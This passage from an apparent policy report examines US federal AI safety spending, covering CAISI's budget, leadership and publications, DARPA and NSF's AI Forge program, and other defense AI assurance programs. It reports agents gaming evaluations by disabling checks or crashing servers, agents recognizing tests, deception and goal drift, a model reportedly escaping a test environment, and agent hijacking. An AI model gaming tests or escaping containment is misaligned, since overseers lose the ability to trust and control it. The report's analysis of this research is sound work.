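CAISI's funding suggests an upper limit on its size. The new employees in the 2027 request would each cost about $200,000 for a full year, including benefits. At that rate, $11 million would pay for about 55 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing, contractors or travel. The real number is probably well below that, unless other parts of NIST or other agencies lend it staff. Hiring 34 more people would therefore be a major expansion, perhaps a doubling. ABC News mentioned staff departures in November 2026 and called the center "tiny," with a budget about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

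### Three directors in four months

CAISI's leadership has been even less stable than its staffing. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days, ABC News reported. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick 2026).

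The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer from Purdue University, as head of NIST only in May. In November he was still CAISI's acting director while also running NIST, which had about 2,700 positions. An acting director can keep tests going but may be reluctant to start a research program that takes years to produce results, because a permanent successor could cancel it.

It is also unclear who now directs CAISI's work. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it around April 2026. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's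 officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The administration's critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others expect the connection to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The request for an extra $16 million gives some support to the second view. However, the administration sent it to Congress in the same month that Lutnick is said to have issued the invitation, so the new arrangement can hardly have caused it. Kratsios's office could not easily pay for CAISI's work itself, because its 2026 budget was smaller than CAISI's. The House Science Committee notes that the office had $8.0 million and an estimated 33 full-time staff that year.

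### The House bill to put CAISI into law

No law establishes CAISI, which is partly why its name and management could change. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST and could close it the same way. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

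Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient" for the duties the bill would give the center. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, more than the president requested for all of NIST's AI work, but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher amount but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, and promised to work on the amount later.

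The bill only authorizes these sums, so even if it became law, the appropriations committees would still decide each year how much to provide. They can also fund CAISI without an authorization, as they did when they allowed it up to $10 million for 2026. The $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration has requested for 2027, so appropriators who treated the lower figure as a guide might give CAISI less than the president wants.

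The bill would do more to make CAISI permanent than to increase its budget. A future commerce secretary could not abolish the center if the law required it, and researchers might be more willing to work there. But Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would both establish CAISI in law and limit many state AI laws. If Congress takes up that version instead, the center's future will depend partly on the much more contentious question of whether states may regulate AI.

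## What NIST's AI center has studied with its money

Since June 2025, when the word "safety" was removed from its name, CAISI has published mostly evaluations of Chinese AI models and advice on how to measure AI. Three of its 16 publications deal with AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The center has tested many more models than it has written about publicly, and in June 2026 the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews. The public record therefore shows only part of what CAISI's budget of about $10 million a year pays for.

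### Sixteen publications, sorted by subject

The center published 16 evaluations, studies and pieces of technical guidance between June 3, 2025 and the start of December 2026, according to NIST's list of the center's releases, the *CAISI Research Blog* and two documents elsewhere on NIST's website. That number includes drafts and joint work with partners, but not five announcements of agreements, initiatives and requests for information. The table places each publication in one group by its main subject, so a study that evaluates a Chinese model is grouped with evaluations of Chinese models even if it mostly tests hacking skills.

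| Main subject | Number | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 6 | Evaluations of DeepSeek's models (twice), Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
| Measurement methods | 6 | Guidance on benchmarks, statistics, monitoring after release, and uplift; an international list of practices; a post on measurement science |
| Misaligned behavior | 3 | A study of cheating on tests, a follow-up post, and guidance on agents that exceed their instructions |
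| Agent security | 1 | A post on a competition to hijack AI agents |
| Cyber or biological misuse alone | 0 | None, though the Chinese-model evaluations cover it |

A different rule would change some of these numbers. The evaluation of Kimi K3 covers only cyberattacks, so it could count as misuse. NIST's November 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), could also count as misuse, because "uplift" is the extra ability people gain from using AI, and evaluators often measure it for dangerous tasks. The follow-up post on cheating could count as measurement, which would leave two publications on misaligned behavior.

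The publications on measurement are mostly about how to avoid drawing wrong conclusions from tests. One distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on a wider range of similar questions, and ExecutiveGov notes that evaluators need different calculations for the two. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives draft advice on making test results valid and reproducible. Alignment researchers could use this work in tests for deception, but others could use it to test unrelated abilities, such as mathematics.

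The post on agent security is about hijacking AI agents with hidden instructions, which NIST describes as a key area of focus for CAISI. This is adversarial robustness research, since the harmful goal comes from the attacker, not the model.

### What CAISI tests in Chinese models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is one example of the center's evaluations. It covers the general abilities, hacking skills, resistance to hijacking, and misuse safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI used ten tasks of this kind to check the model's safeguards, and GLM-5.2 never refused to help. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But none of the publicly known hijacking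 attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

These tests measure what a model can do, which requests it will carry out, and whether an attacker can take it over. CAISI reported no tests of whether GLM-5.2 deceives its users or pursues goals of its own.

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was narrower. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the model attacked a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators had told the model to attack, so the exercise doesn't show what it would do uninstructed. That question became relevant in August, when, according to a letter by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, the same model escaped a testing environment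 (Khanna (2026)).

### Agents that cheat on tests

CAISI's December 2025 study of cheating is the closest it has come to publishing an experiment on misalignment. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the study, defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for agents that had cheated, rather than setting up new tests to tempt models into cheating.

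Hamin and Edelman divided the cases into two types. In "solution contamination," the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked. In "grader gaming," it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. For each test, they estimated the share of records in which an agent had succeeded by cheating:

| Test | What the agents did | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
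| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on servers) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

All four figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. The last is by far the highest, at about one record in 21. It may reflect the test's design more than the agents' behavior, because the test counts a crashed server as a success, so an agent can pass easily with a crude attack.

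The cases also differ in how clearly they involve misalignment. An agent that disables the checks on its own code has defeated the purpose of the task, much like one that deletes its tests. But if nobody has told an agent not to search the internet for help, it may only be doing what a human programmer would do. Hamin and Edelman were mainly concerned with accurate scores, and advised evaluators to read the records, close loopholes and give agents clear rules. An alignment researcher would want to know whether agents still cheat after someone forbids it, whether they hide it, and whether training against it works.

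Still, the method is useful for alignment because it catches misbehavior that happened in ordinary testing, when nobody was trying to provoke it. Similar tools could search for other forms of deception. The method also costs little because CAISI already had the records.

### Guidance for agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026, CAISI published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. It contains ten voluntary practices and no experiments.

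Its most important contribution is to define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions break the limits its operator set on the task or undermine human oversight. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the hijacking is not primarily a control incident. The definition covers unauthorized payments and messages to outsiders as well as computer break-ins. It is broader than misalignment, since an agent might exceed its limits because it misunderstood them.

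The advice is what alignment researchers call AI control. Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict communication among them to prevent unauthorized coordination, and watch for ways an agent could copy the model it runs on. They should also assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." After an incident, they should check and strengthen containment before letting the agents resume work.

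CAISI had mentioned misalignment earlier, in a January request for information on securing AI agents that included models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among the risks (Federal Register, 2026). Other parts of NIST have also addressed the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report from its cybersecurity program on a May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants and covered unintended actions by AI as well as attacks and misuse.

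### How the record compares with the budget priorities

In their June 2026 budget presentation, Gates and Szakal said CAISI would use additional money to work on cyber threats, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and the state of AI progress. The center's publications fit this list well. All six of its evaluations are of Chinese models, and they also track AI progress. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model from six months earlier. It put the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

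Misalignment is not on the list. It is also not among the five focus areas that CAISI's chief of staff presented in March 2026, which concern the adoption of American AI, competition with China, and security (NIST). NIST's full budget submission does not mention it in the justification for CAISI's increase. CAISI has therefore published more on misaligned behavior than one would expect from its stated priorities, probably because the behavior interferes with work that is a priority. Evaluators cannot rank Chinese and American models fairly if some of them cheat, and a company cannot secure an agent that ignores its limits.

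### The pause on public reports

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of NSA and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with AI developers and researchers.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

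It is reasonable to keep some results secret for national security, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. The argument for secrecy is weaker for results on censorship or cheating.

Within weeks, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to White House officials Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He supported a role for NSA but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

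The pause was never complete. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 evaluation on July 17, and the center later published the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 evaluations, the October guidance and the November draft. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause in November when it reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research." But every evaluation since the pause has been of a Chinese model.

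Some results are also missing from the evaluations that CAISI did publish. In late 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic (NIST). The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this in an August letter. He also raised the center's lack of a permanent leader, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

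### The dispute over independence

According to the Associated Press, some critics worry that CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House could lead to altered or muted findings. The pause makes that worry somewhat more credible. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped the government would leave such work to "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts." *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that the administration had already sidelined CAISI. It cites the pause, the removal of a new director after four days, and the unexplained deletion of a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

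CAISI wrote the October guidance with two much larger security agencies, which lends some support to the opposing view that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. The center has not received more money so far.

CAISI belongs to a department whose head the president can dismiss, so it was never legally independent. But its distance from the White House made it harder for officials there to shape individual reports. No public evidence shows that White House officials have changed a finding, but they have reportedly influenced what CAISI publishes, and outsiders cannot check unpublished findings. That limit matters more because the administration relies on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing," and the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

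### What the unpublished work could contain

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, according to the Miami Herald. It had published three evaluation reports since the renaming. Most of its testing is probably not public, although the 40 may include tests from the Safety Institute's time and one report can cover several models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements with companies in May 2026 meant to expand the testing.

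CAISI's spending on alignment is hard to estimate from its publications. Three of the 16, or 19%, are about misaligned behavior. If every publication cost the same, that share of a $10 million budget would be $1.9 million. The actual amount may be well under that, because the publications required different amounts of work. For the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran a large model on its own cloud servers and used about a dozen tests, while the cheating study had two authors and reused old records.

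CAISI's unpublished work could make the true share higher or lower than 19%. The center may have looked for deception or cheating in American models under its agreements with their developers, in which case the public record understates its alignment research. If most of the unpublished work is on hacking and weapons, as its mission and budget priorities suggest, the true share is lower. The only firm upper limit on its alignment spending is its whole budget. CAISI could narrow the range without revealing secret results by publishing how much staff time it spends on each subject.

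## AI Forge, the DARPA and NSF program for interpretability and control

On June 1, 2026, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a program for university research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Its first call for proposals had closed by late August. It is unclear whether any university has received money since then. Projects in the first round could cost at most $1.5 million each, not counting computing, so AI Forge is probably small for a federal research program.

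### From a workshop to a call for proposals

DARPA let the eight companies that build AI and the chief AI officers of the agencies that use it help choose the problems. They agreed on a set of research challenges at the January 2026 workshop. DARPA lists no universities among the participants, although universities are supposed to do the research.

On June 1, DARPA published the challenges in its guide for researchers and asked universities what they could contribute. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), was a survey and offered no money. Universities had three weeks to describe their expertise, computing facilities and ties to the defense industry in up to eight pages, and to rank the three subjects by interest. Each could send only one response, approved by a senior administrator. DARPA also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard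 terms within 30 days of winning it. Many universities take much longer because their lawyers review terms on publication and intellectual property.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. That may be too strong, since responding required little of a university and didn't commit it to anything. But the number shows that interest extends well beyond the few universities best known for AI safety research. In late August 2026, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions, probably mostly the same ones that had responded in June. They included MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as smaller institutions such as the University of North Georgia. Stanford and Princeton were not on the list.

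### How a university gets money

DARPA runs the competition with Riverside Research, a nonprofit that administers the "forum" of universities, companies and agencies through which the program works, and GovSignals, a company that operates the website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes each step from joining the forum to demonstrating results. Suppose the university team from the earlier NSF grant example, which wants to study concealed goals in language models, applies to AI Forge instead.

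The team's university must first join the forum. It applies through an online portal and does not need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. When a funding cycle opens, Riverside sends forum members the call for proposals. The team then writes an abstract of up to five pages about one of the program's challenges. It attaches a cost estimate, a list of any existing intellectual property, the key researchers' CVs and a letter of endorsement from the university's administration.

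A university can submit only one abstract per cycle, and if it sends two, Riverside will have only the first valid one evaluated. The concealed-goal team may therefore have to compete with colleagues who work on data poisoning or drone vision before anyone outside the university reads its idea. At a university with several strong AI groups, this internal selection could eliminate more good alignment projects than the national competition does. Researchers can partly avoid the limit by joining another university's team, since any number of abstracts may name them as co-leaders.

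Riverside passes the abstracts to the program's Governing Council, which invites some teams to a Pitch Day. The team leader or a co-leader presents the project, preferably in person, and the university normally pays for travel. The council then picks the winners. GovSignals does not list the council's members. It does name 13 government sponsors of the program, and all but NSF and CAISI are in defense or intelligence.

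If the team wins, Riverside negotiates a subcontract with the university for a 12-month project. At the end, the team demonstrates its results to the council. The process is much faster than an NSF grant competition. Universities answered DARPA's survey by June 22, and applications for the first cycle had closed about two months later.

Subcontracts make the money harder to trace. Universities sign with Riverside rather than DARPA, so the main federal record of the contract will probably name Riverside as the recipient. The universities may appear only in separate subcontract records, which are often late or incomplete. DARPA can also commit money to Riverside months before any researcher is paid, so a large obligation for AI Forge in fiscal year 2026 would not prove that a university had started work that year.

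DARPA requires a project's leader and co-leaders to be US citizens or permanent residents, and the leader must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project. A researcher on an H-1B work visa may serve as technical lead but not as a formal leader. Foreign participants, including permanent residents, must file extra paperwork, and they need approval before they take part in the pitch phase. Staff of the Energy Department's national laboratories cannot participate, so AI Forge does not support the department's AI work.

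### Computing, models and intellectual property

Many academic alignment researchers cannot afford to run large experiments on the most capable models. DARPA wants AI Forge to give them access to such models and to the computing power they need. In the first cycle, this means credits for cloud computing or for using a company's models, not hardware on campus.

Applicants estimate and justify how much computing they need, but they leave its cost out of their main budget. There is no fixed limit on computing per project. For some experiments, the credits could be worth more than the salaries, for example if the concealed-goal team has to train dozens of versions of a large model. It is not clear how DARPA and the AI companies will share the cost of computing.

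It also isn't clear how much researchers will be able to see inside the companies' models. A team can study an agent's behavior by giving it tasks and recording what it does. But much interpretability research requires the model's internal activity, which companies rarely show to outsiders because it could help competitors copy their work. Credits alone don't provide that access, and teams without it would have to use models whose weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download.

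The intellectual property rules are unusually open. GovSignals states that projects should release their results under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use and modify the work, including for profit. DARPA encourages Apache 2.0 and may approve equivalent licenses. In its June request, DARPA told universities not to respond if they would not accept shared intellectual property.

The research must also qualify as "fundamental research," a federal category for unclassified work that researchers can ordinarily publish. This makes AI Forge more useful to outsiders than much of CAISI's testing. If a team finds a reliable way to detect concealed goals in AI models, every AI company should be able to use it and independent researchers should be able to test it.

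### What the fifteen challenges ask for

DARPA divides the program into three "thrusts," or research areas, with five challenges each. In interpretability, it wants explanations that people can act on during a mission and explanations that help scientists understand a model. In control, it wants AI systems to carry out their operators' intent and to stay within limits when they fail to do so. In adversarial robustness, it wants systems that keep working while an enemy attacks them.

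The table sorts the challenges by how closely they relate to alignment. A "direct" link means DARPA justifies the research by citing misspecified goals, internal misalignment, or an AI agent's deception or awareness of being tested. A "partial" link means alignment researchers could use the results, but DARPA mainly has other failures in mind.

| Link to alignment | Challenge | Thrust | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
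| Direct | Steerability | Control | Build models that follow operators' intent and ask for help when unsure |
| Direct | Sandboxing | Control | Contain agents that may not be trustworthy |
| Direct | Predictive evaluation | Control | Design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use |
| Partial | Causal interpretability | Interpretability | Find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision |
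| Partial | Long-horizon failures | Interpretability | Trace failures that emerge over many steps, without seeing inside the model |
| Partial | Automated interpretability | Interpretability | Produce and check explanations without relying on experts |
| Partial | Agent interpretability | Interpretability | Trace an agent's goals, plans, tool use and memory |
| Partial | Scientific evaluation | Interpretability | Check scientific results from AI that surpasses human experts |
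| Partial | Provenance | Control | Record where a system's parts came from and what has changed |
| Partial | Runtime control | Control | Correct or pause an agent when it departs from its operator's intent |
| Weak | Training data | Robustness | Limit the harm from data that an attacker has tampered with |
| Weak | Adaptive adversaries | Robustness | Defend against attackers that learn from repeated attempts |
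| Weak | Multi-agent defense | Robustness | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker takes over some of them |
| Weak | Continual learning | Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning after release |
| Weak | Robustness benchmarks | Robustness | Measure resistance to attack in a way that officials can rely on |

By this rule, three of the fifteen challenges are directly about alignment. A looser rule would add at least runtime control, which is about stopping agents that depart from their instructions, and agent interpretability, which includes how an agent forms its goals. In all, ten of the challenges could help alignment researchers.

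### The challenges closest to alignment

In the steerability challenge, DARPA describes many AI failures as "failures of intent" and gives two causes. The first is goal misspecification, in which the training objective does not capture what people wanted. The programming agent that deletes tests to get a clean result is an example, if its training rewarded it only for passing them.

The second is goal misgeneralization. Alignment researchers usually use this term for a system that stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skillfully to the right and often ignored the coin. DARPA instead defines the term as a learned capability that works in training but fails badly in a new situation. That definition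 would also cover the earlier satellite-image model that fails in winter. A project on such ordinary failures could therefore win money under the steerability challenge without studying an AI system's goals.

DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that reliably gauges its own uncertainty and stops to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This would help when a model has not identified what its operators want, but less when it has and pursues something else, since it may then not be uncertain at all. DARPA asks for separate tests of whether models adhere to operators' intent, which could cover the second case.

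The sandboxing challenge is based on the assumption that the agent itself may be untrustworthy, as is AI control in the narrower sense that alignment researchers use. DARPA wants sandboxes (restricted environments for running software) with limits that researchers can prove will hold. The intended uses include containing an AI scientist that begins to act harmfully and preventing an agent that handles material at several levels of secrecy from leaking it between levels.

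Strict containment slows agents down. An agent that takes thousands of actions an hour becomes too slow to be useful if a person or a second program has to approve each one. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the others later or by sampling. Researchers would then have to work out which actions are high-stakes, which is hard because harm can come from a series of individually harmless steps.

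The evaluation challenge concerns the reliability of tests. DARPA notes that capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment, so a good score may not predict what they will do afterward. It wants tests that change over time and introduce sudden disruptions, and it wants evaluators to deliberately look for deception and "goal drift," a gradual change in what an agent is trying to achieve. It also wants estimates of the risk of rare catastrophic failures, which may not show up in an average score. An agent that behaves well in 9,999 of 10,000 trials might still be unacceptable if its one failure involves firing a weapon.

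CAISI's study of cheating in old test records dealt with a simpler version of this problem, since anyone who looks for cheating in the records can see it. An agent that behaves well because it recognizes a test may leave no such evidence, so researchers need new methods as well as more careful reading of the records.

### Challenges with a less direct link

The interpretability challenges would mostly produce general tools. DARPA says many current methods show only that an input feature mattered to a decision. It wants to know which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. An alignment researcher could use the answer to look for a hidden goal, and a maintenance officer could use it to find out why a model keeps misreading one type of engine. DARPA also hopes the same tools will extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

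An AI system used to automate this work can produce a fluent but wrong explanation of a model's behavior, and people may trust the model more because of it. DARPA therefore wants researchers to keep checking the explanations against the model's actual behavior.

The challenge on long-horizon failures is premised on investigators being unable to see inside the model, which fits agencies that buy AI from companies that keep its inner workings secret. For example, if a planning agent made a disastrous choice at step 400 because of a misleading document it read at step 12, investigators would need records detailed enough to find the document and a way to test whether removing it would have prevented the failure.

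The stated purpose of the scientific evaluation challenge is to speed up discovery, but it is also relevant to alignment because it requires people to judge work that they could not have produced and may not fully understand. Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term DARPA also uses. If a method lets chemists check a better chemist's results, a similar method might let programmers check code from an AI system that programs better than they do. DARPA adds that any AI judges used for this purpose need testing too.

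Adversarial robustness is further from alignment because an outside attacker supplies the harmful goal. A team can do excellent work on all five robustness challenges without studying whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended. Still, a test that detects backdoors, which are hidden behaviors an attacker plants through training data, might also detect a concealed goal that arose without an attacker. Protections against agents that an enemy has taken over could also limit the damage from misaligned agents.

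### Changes for the second cycle

DARPA planned from the start to revise the challenges every six months. For the second cycle it reduced them from fifteen to nine and added AI assurance as a fourth thrust, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Interpretability, robustness and assurance now have two challenges each, and control has three.

Some of the changes mostly rearrange topics. For example, the topic of checking scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise moved from interpretability to assurance. Steerability is still in the control category, where a challenge on enforcing "authorized bounds" probably continues the work on sandboxing. Interpretability and robustness lost the most challenges, each going from five to two.

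The most important addition for alignment is a challenge on controlling AI that does research and development on its own. In the first cycle, DARPA's only mention of this was an AI scientist that goes wrong, given as one use for a sandbox. The new challenge could include AI systems that help build other AI systems, which many alignment researchers consider especially dangerous because mistakes in one system could carry over to the next. It could also be mainly about automated chemistry laboratories.

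Frequent revision keeps the program current but makes planning harder. A team that loses in one cycle can improve its proposal and try again only if the idea fits the next set of challenges. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months and planned to publish the next schedule on October 23, 2026.

### Awards and budget

The program's website showed no active projects in late August 2026. No awards appear to have become public by the start of December, although Riverside may have signed subcontracts that neither it nor the universities have announced. The program's total budget also seems to be unpublished. DARPA and NSF announced the program jointly but did not say how they would divide the cost.

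In June, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more each. For the first cycle, it capped awards at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead. The table assumes three to ten awards a year and shows roughly what they would cost at different sizes. These totals are hypothetical, not reported spending.

| Assumed awards per year | At $750,000 each | At $1.5 million each | At $3 million each |
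|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.25 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| 6 | $4.5 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| 10 | $7.5 million | $15 million | $30 million |

The $1.5 million maximum is the only firm figure in the table. If it applied all year, the program would spend between $2.25 million and $15 million on university projects. If DARPA later allowed $3 million per project, the upper end would double. The mid-range figures in the table are close to CAISI's entire 2026 budget of about $10 million, so even a modest AI Forge would add substantially to federal spending on these subjects.

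These totals leave out computing credits, Riverside's fees, the cost of the website and DARPA's own staff. Universities pay their overheads out of the awards. If a university adds 50% to a project's direct costs to cover buildings and administration, a $1.5 million award leaves $1 million for the research. That could pay for part of a professor's time and a small group of postdoctoral researchers and students for a year.

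Competition for funding could be intense. If all 129 institutions submitted an abstract in the same cycle and five won, fewer than 4% would succeed. The real rate should be higher because some universities won't apply, but the program could still fund only a small part of the interest DARPA cites as evidence of demand.

### Does the focus on national security help or narrow the research?

DARPA's main argument for AI Forge is that companies neglect problems without an immediate commercial payoff. Program manager Matthew Marge adds in DARPA's announcement that the research needs both enormous computing resources and close attention to a mission, which companies and universities can't easily combine on their own. University researchers can work on hard questions with no product in view, but few universities can afford to study frontier models at scale.

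The argument is convincing for needs that are mostly specific to government. Few commercial customers need an agent that moves between classification levels, or evidence strong enough to certify an AI system for use in combat. The argument is less convincing for interpretability, containment and the problem of agents recognizing when they are being tested. The leading AI companies already study these subjects, partly because an agent that escapes its limits can harm the company that built it. DARPA says it wants to complement the companies' work, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies are doing in private.

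The companies' involvement could help here, since they know which problems their own researchers have set aside. But it could also let them steer public money toward work they would otherwise have paid for. DARPA tells companies that the program will let them "leverage the brainpower" of top university researchers and help shape how the government verifies AI. The open-source rule limits the risk of such steering, because a company that influences the choice of projects must share the results with its competitors. University research can also be worth funding when companies are already doing similar work, because outsiders can check published work and a company has an interest in concluding that its own model is safe.

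The military purpose probably does not narrow the technical questions much. A method for detecting concealed goals in an agent that plans supply convoys should also be useful for an agent that writes commercial software. The purpose has more influence on what counts as success. DARPA wants the research to speed up the adoption of AI, and it repeatedly asks for controls that do not reduce a system's performance on its mission. In the continual learning challenge, DARPA holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks. A team that wanted to investigate whether such systems are safe enough to use at all would have to argue against that premise.

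The Governing Council could still support that kind of work, for instance by counting it as a success when a team presents good evidence that a safeguard fails. If the council mostly rewards impressive demonstrations, teams will have a reason to choose problems they already know how to solve. The first awards will be the best evidence of which kind of result it prefers.

The one-year limit may restrict alignment research more than the military focus does. Twelve months is enough to test a monitoring method on existing agents, especially for a group that already has the staff and software, but too short to train a new doctoral student or follow how a model's goals change over several generations of training. In its July 2026 research memo, the White House asked agencies for more grants lasting five years or longer, and AI Forge departs from that advice. A team with a promising result after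 a year would have to find a longer grant elsewhere or win another competition, under challenges that DARPA may have rewritten by then.

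## Other defense and intelligence research programs on AI assurance

DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, have several other programs on AI assurance where a university team could seek funding after its one-year AI Forge project ends. Most concern systems that are unreliable or under attack, and none of the public ones is mainly about models with wrong goals. Public notices show at least $10.4 million in contracts for two of the DARPA programs, AI Quantified and SABER. The full cost of the programs is hard to find because budget documents combine them with unrelated research, and some of the work is classified.

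### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

DARPA funded interpretability research before large language models came into wide use. Its Explainable AI program began in 2017, when neural networks had become good at recognizing images but an analyst could not tell why a network had labeled an object a missile launcher. DARPA funded about a dozen teams to build models that explained their decisions and to test whether the explanations helped people.

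Many teams produced heat maps showing which parts of an image most influenced a decision. Others looked inside the network, including an MIT group that received program funding. The group found single units in image models that responded to concepts such as trees or doors, then switched units off to see how the output changed. Interpretability researchers now do similar experiments on language models.

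In tests with users, people generally preferred systems that explained themselves, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but complicated ones took so much effort to read that they could make people perform worse. Some heat maps were also misleading. In 2018, researchers replaced a model's learned numbers with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced much the same heat maps, so those maps revealed little about what the model had learned.

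DARPA ended the program in 2021 and released much of the software as an open toolkit. The program did not solve the problem of finding the internal cause of a decision, so AI Forge includes a challenge on the same subject.

### Wrong goals, or attacks and errors?

The later programs' ratings in the table depend on whether a successful result would help someone detect or correct a model whose own goals are wrong. A program gets a low rating if its results would help only with models that are unreliable or under attack.

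| Program | Research question | Public sign of activity | Help with wrong goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Quantified (DARPA) | Can mathematics guarantee how a model will perform in untested situations? | Progress talk in 2026 | Some |
| SABER (DARPA) | Can a red team defeat the AI in military vehicles and aircraft? | Contracts in February 2026 | Almost none |
| CLARA (DARPA) | Can machine learning and formal logic be combined in systems that people can verify? | Call for proposals | Some |
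| DICE (DARPA) | Can many AI agents coordinate without a central controller? | Call for proposals in 2026 | Unclear |
| In the Moment (DARPA) | Can an algorithm decide as a trusted person would? | Probably in the 2026 budget | Some |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Has someone planted a hidden trigger in a model? | Appears to have ended | Some |
| BENGAL (IARPA) | What faults make language models risky for intelligence work? | Unclear | Little |
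| Bordeaux (DARPA) | Classified | Call for proposals in March 2026 | Unknown |

### AI Quantified

AI developers mostly evaluate models by giving them tests like the ones people take. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* points out that a model might answer differently if someone reworded a question. The program's researchers are trying to prove mathematically what a model can do and when it will fail.

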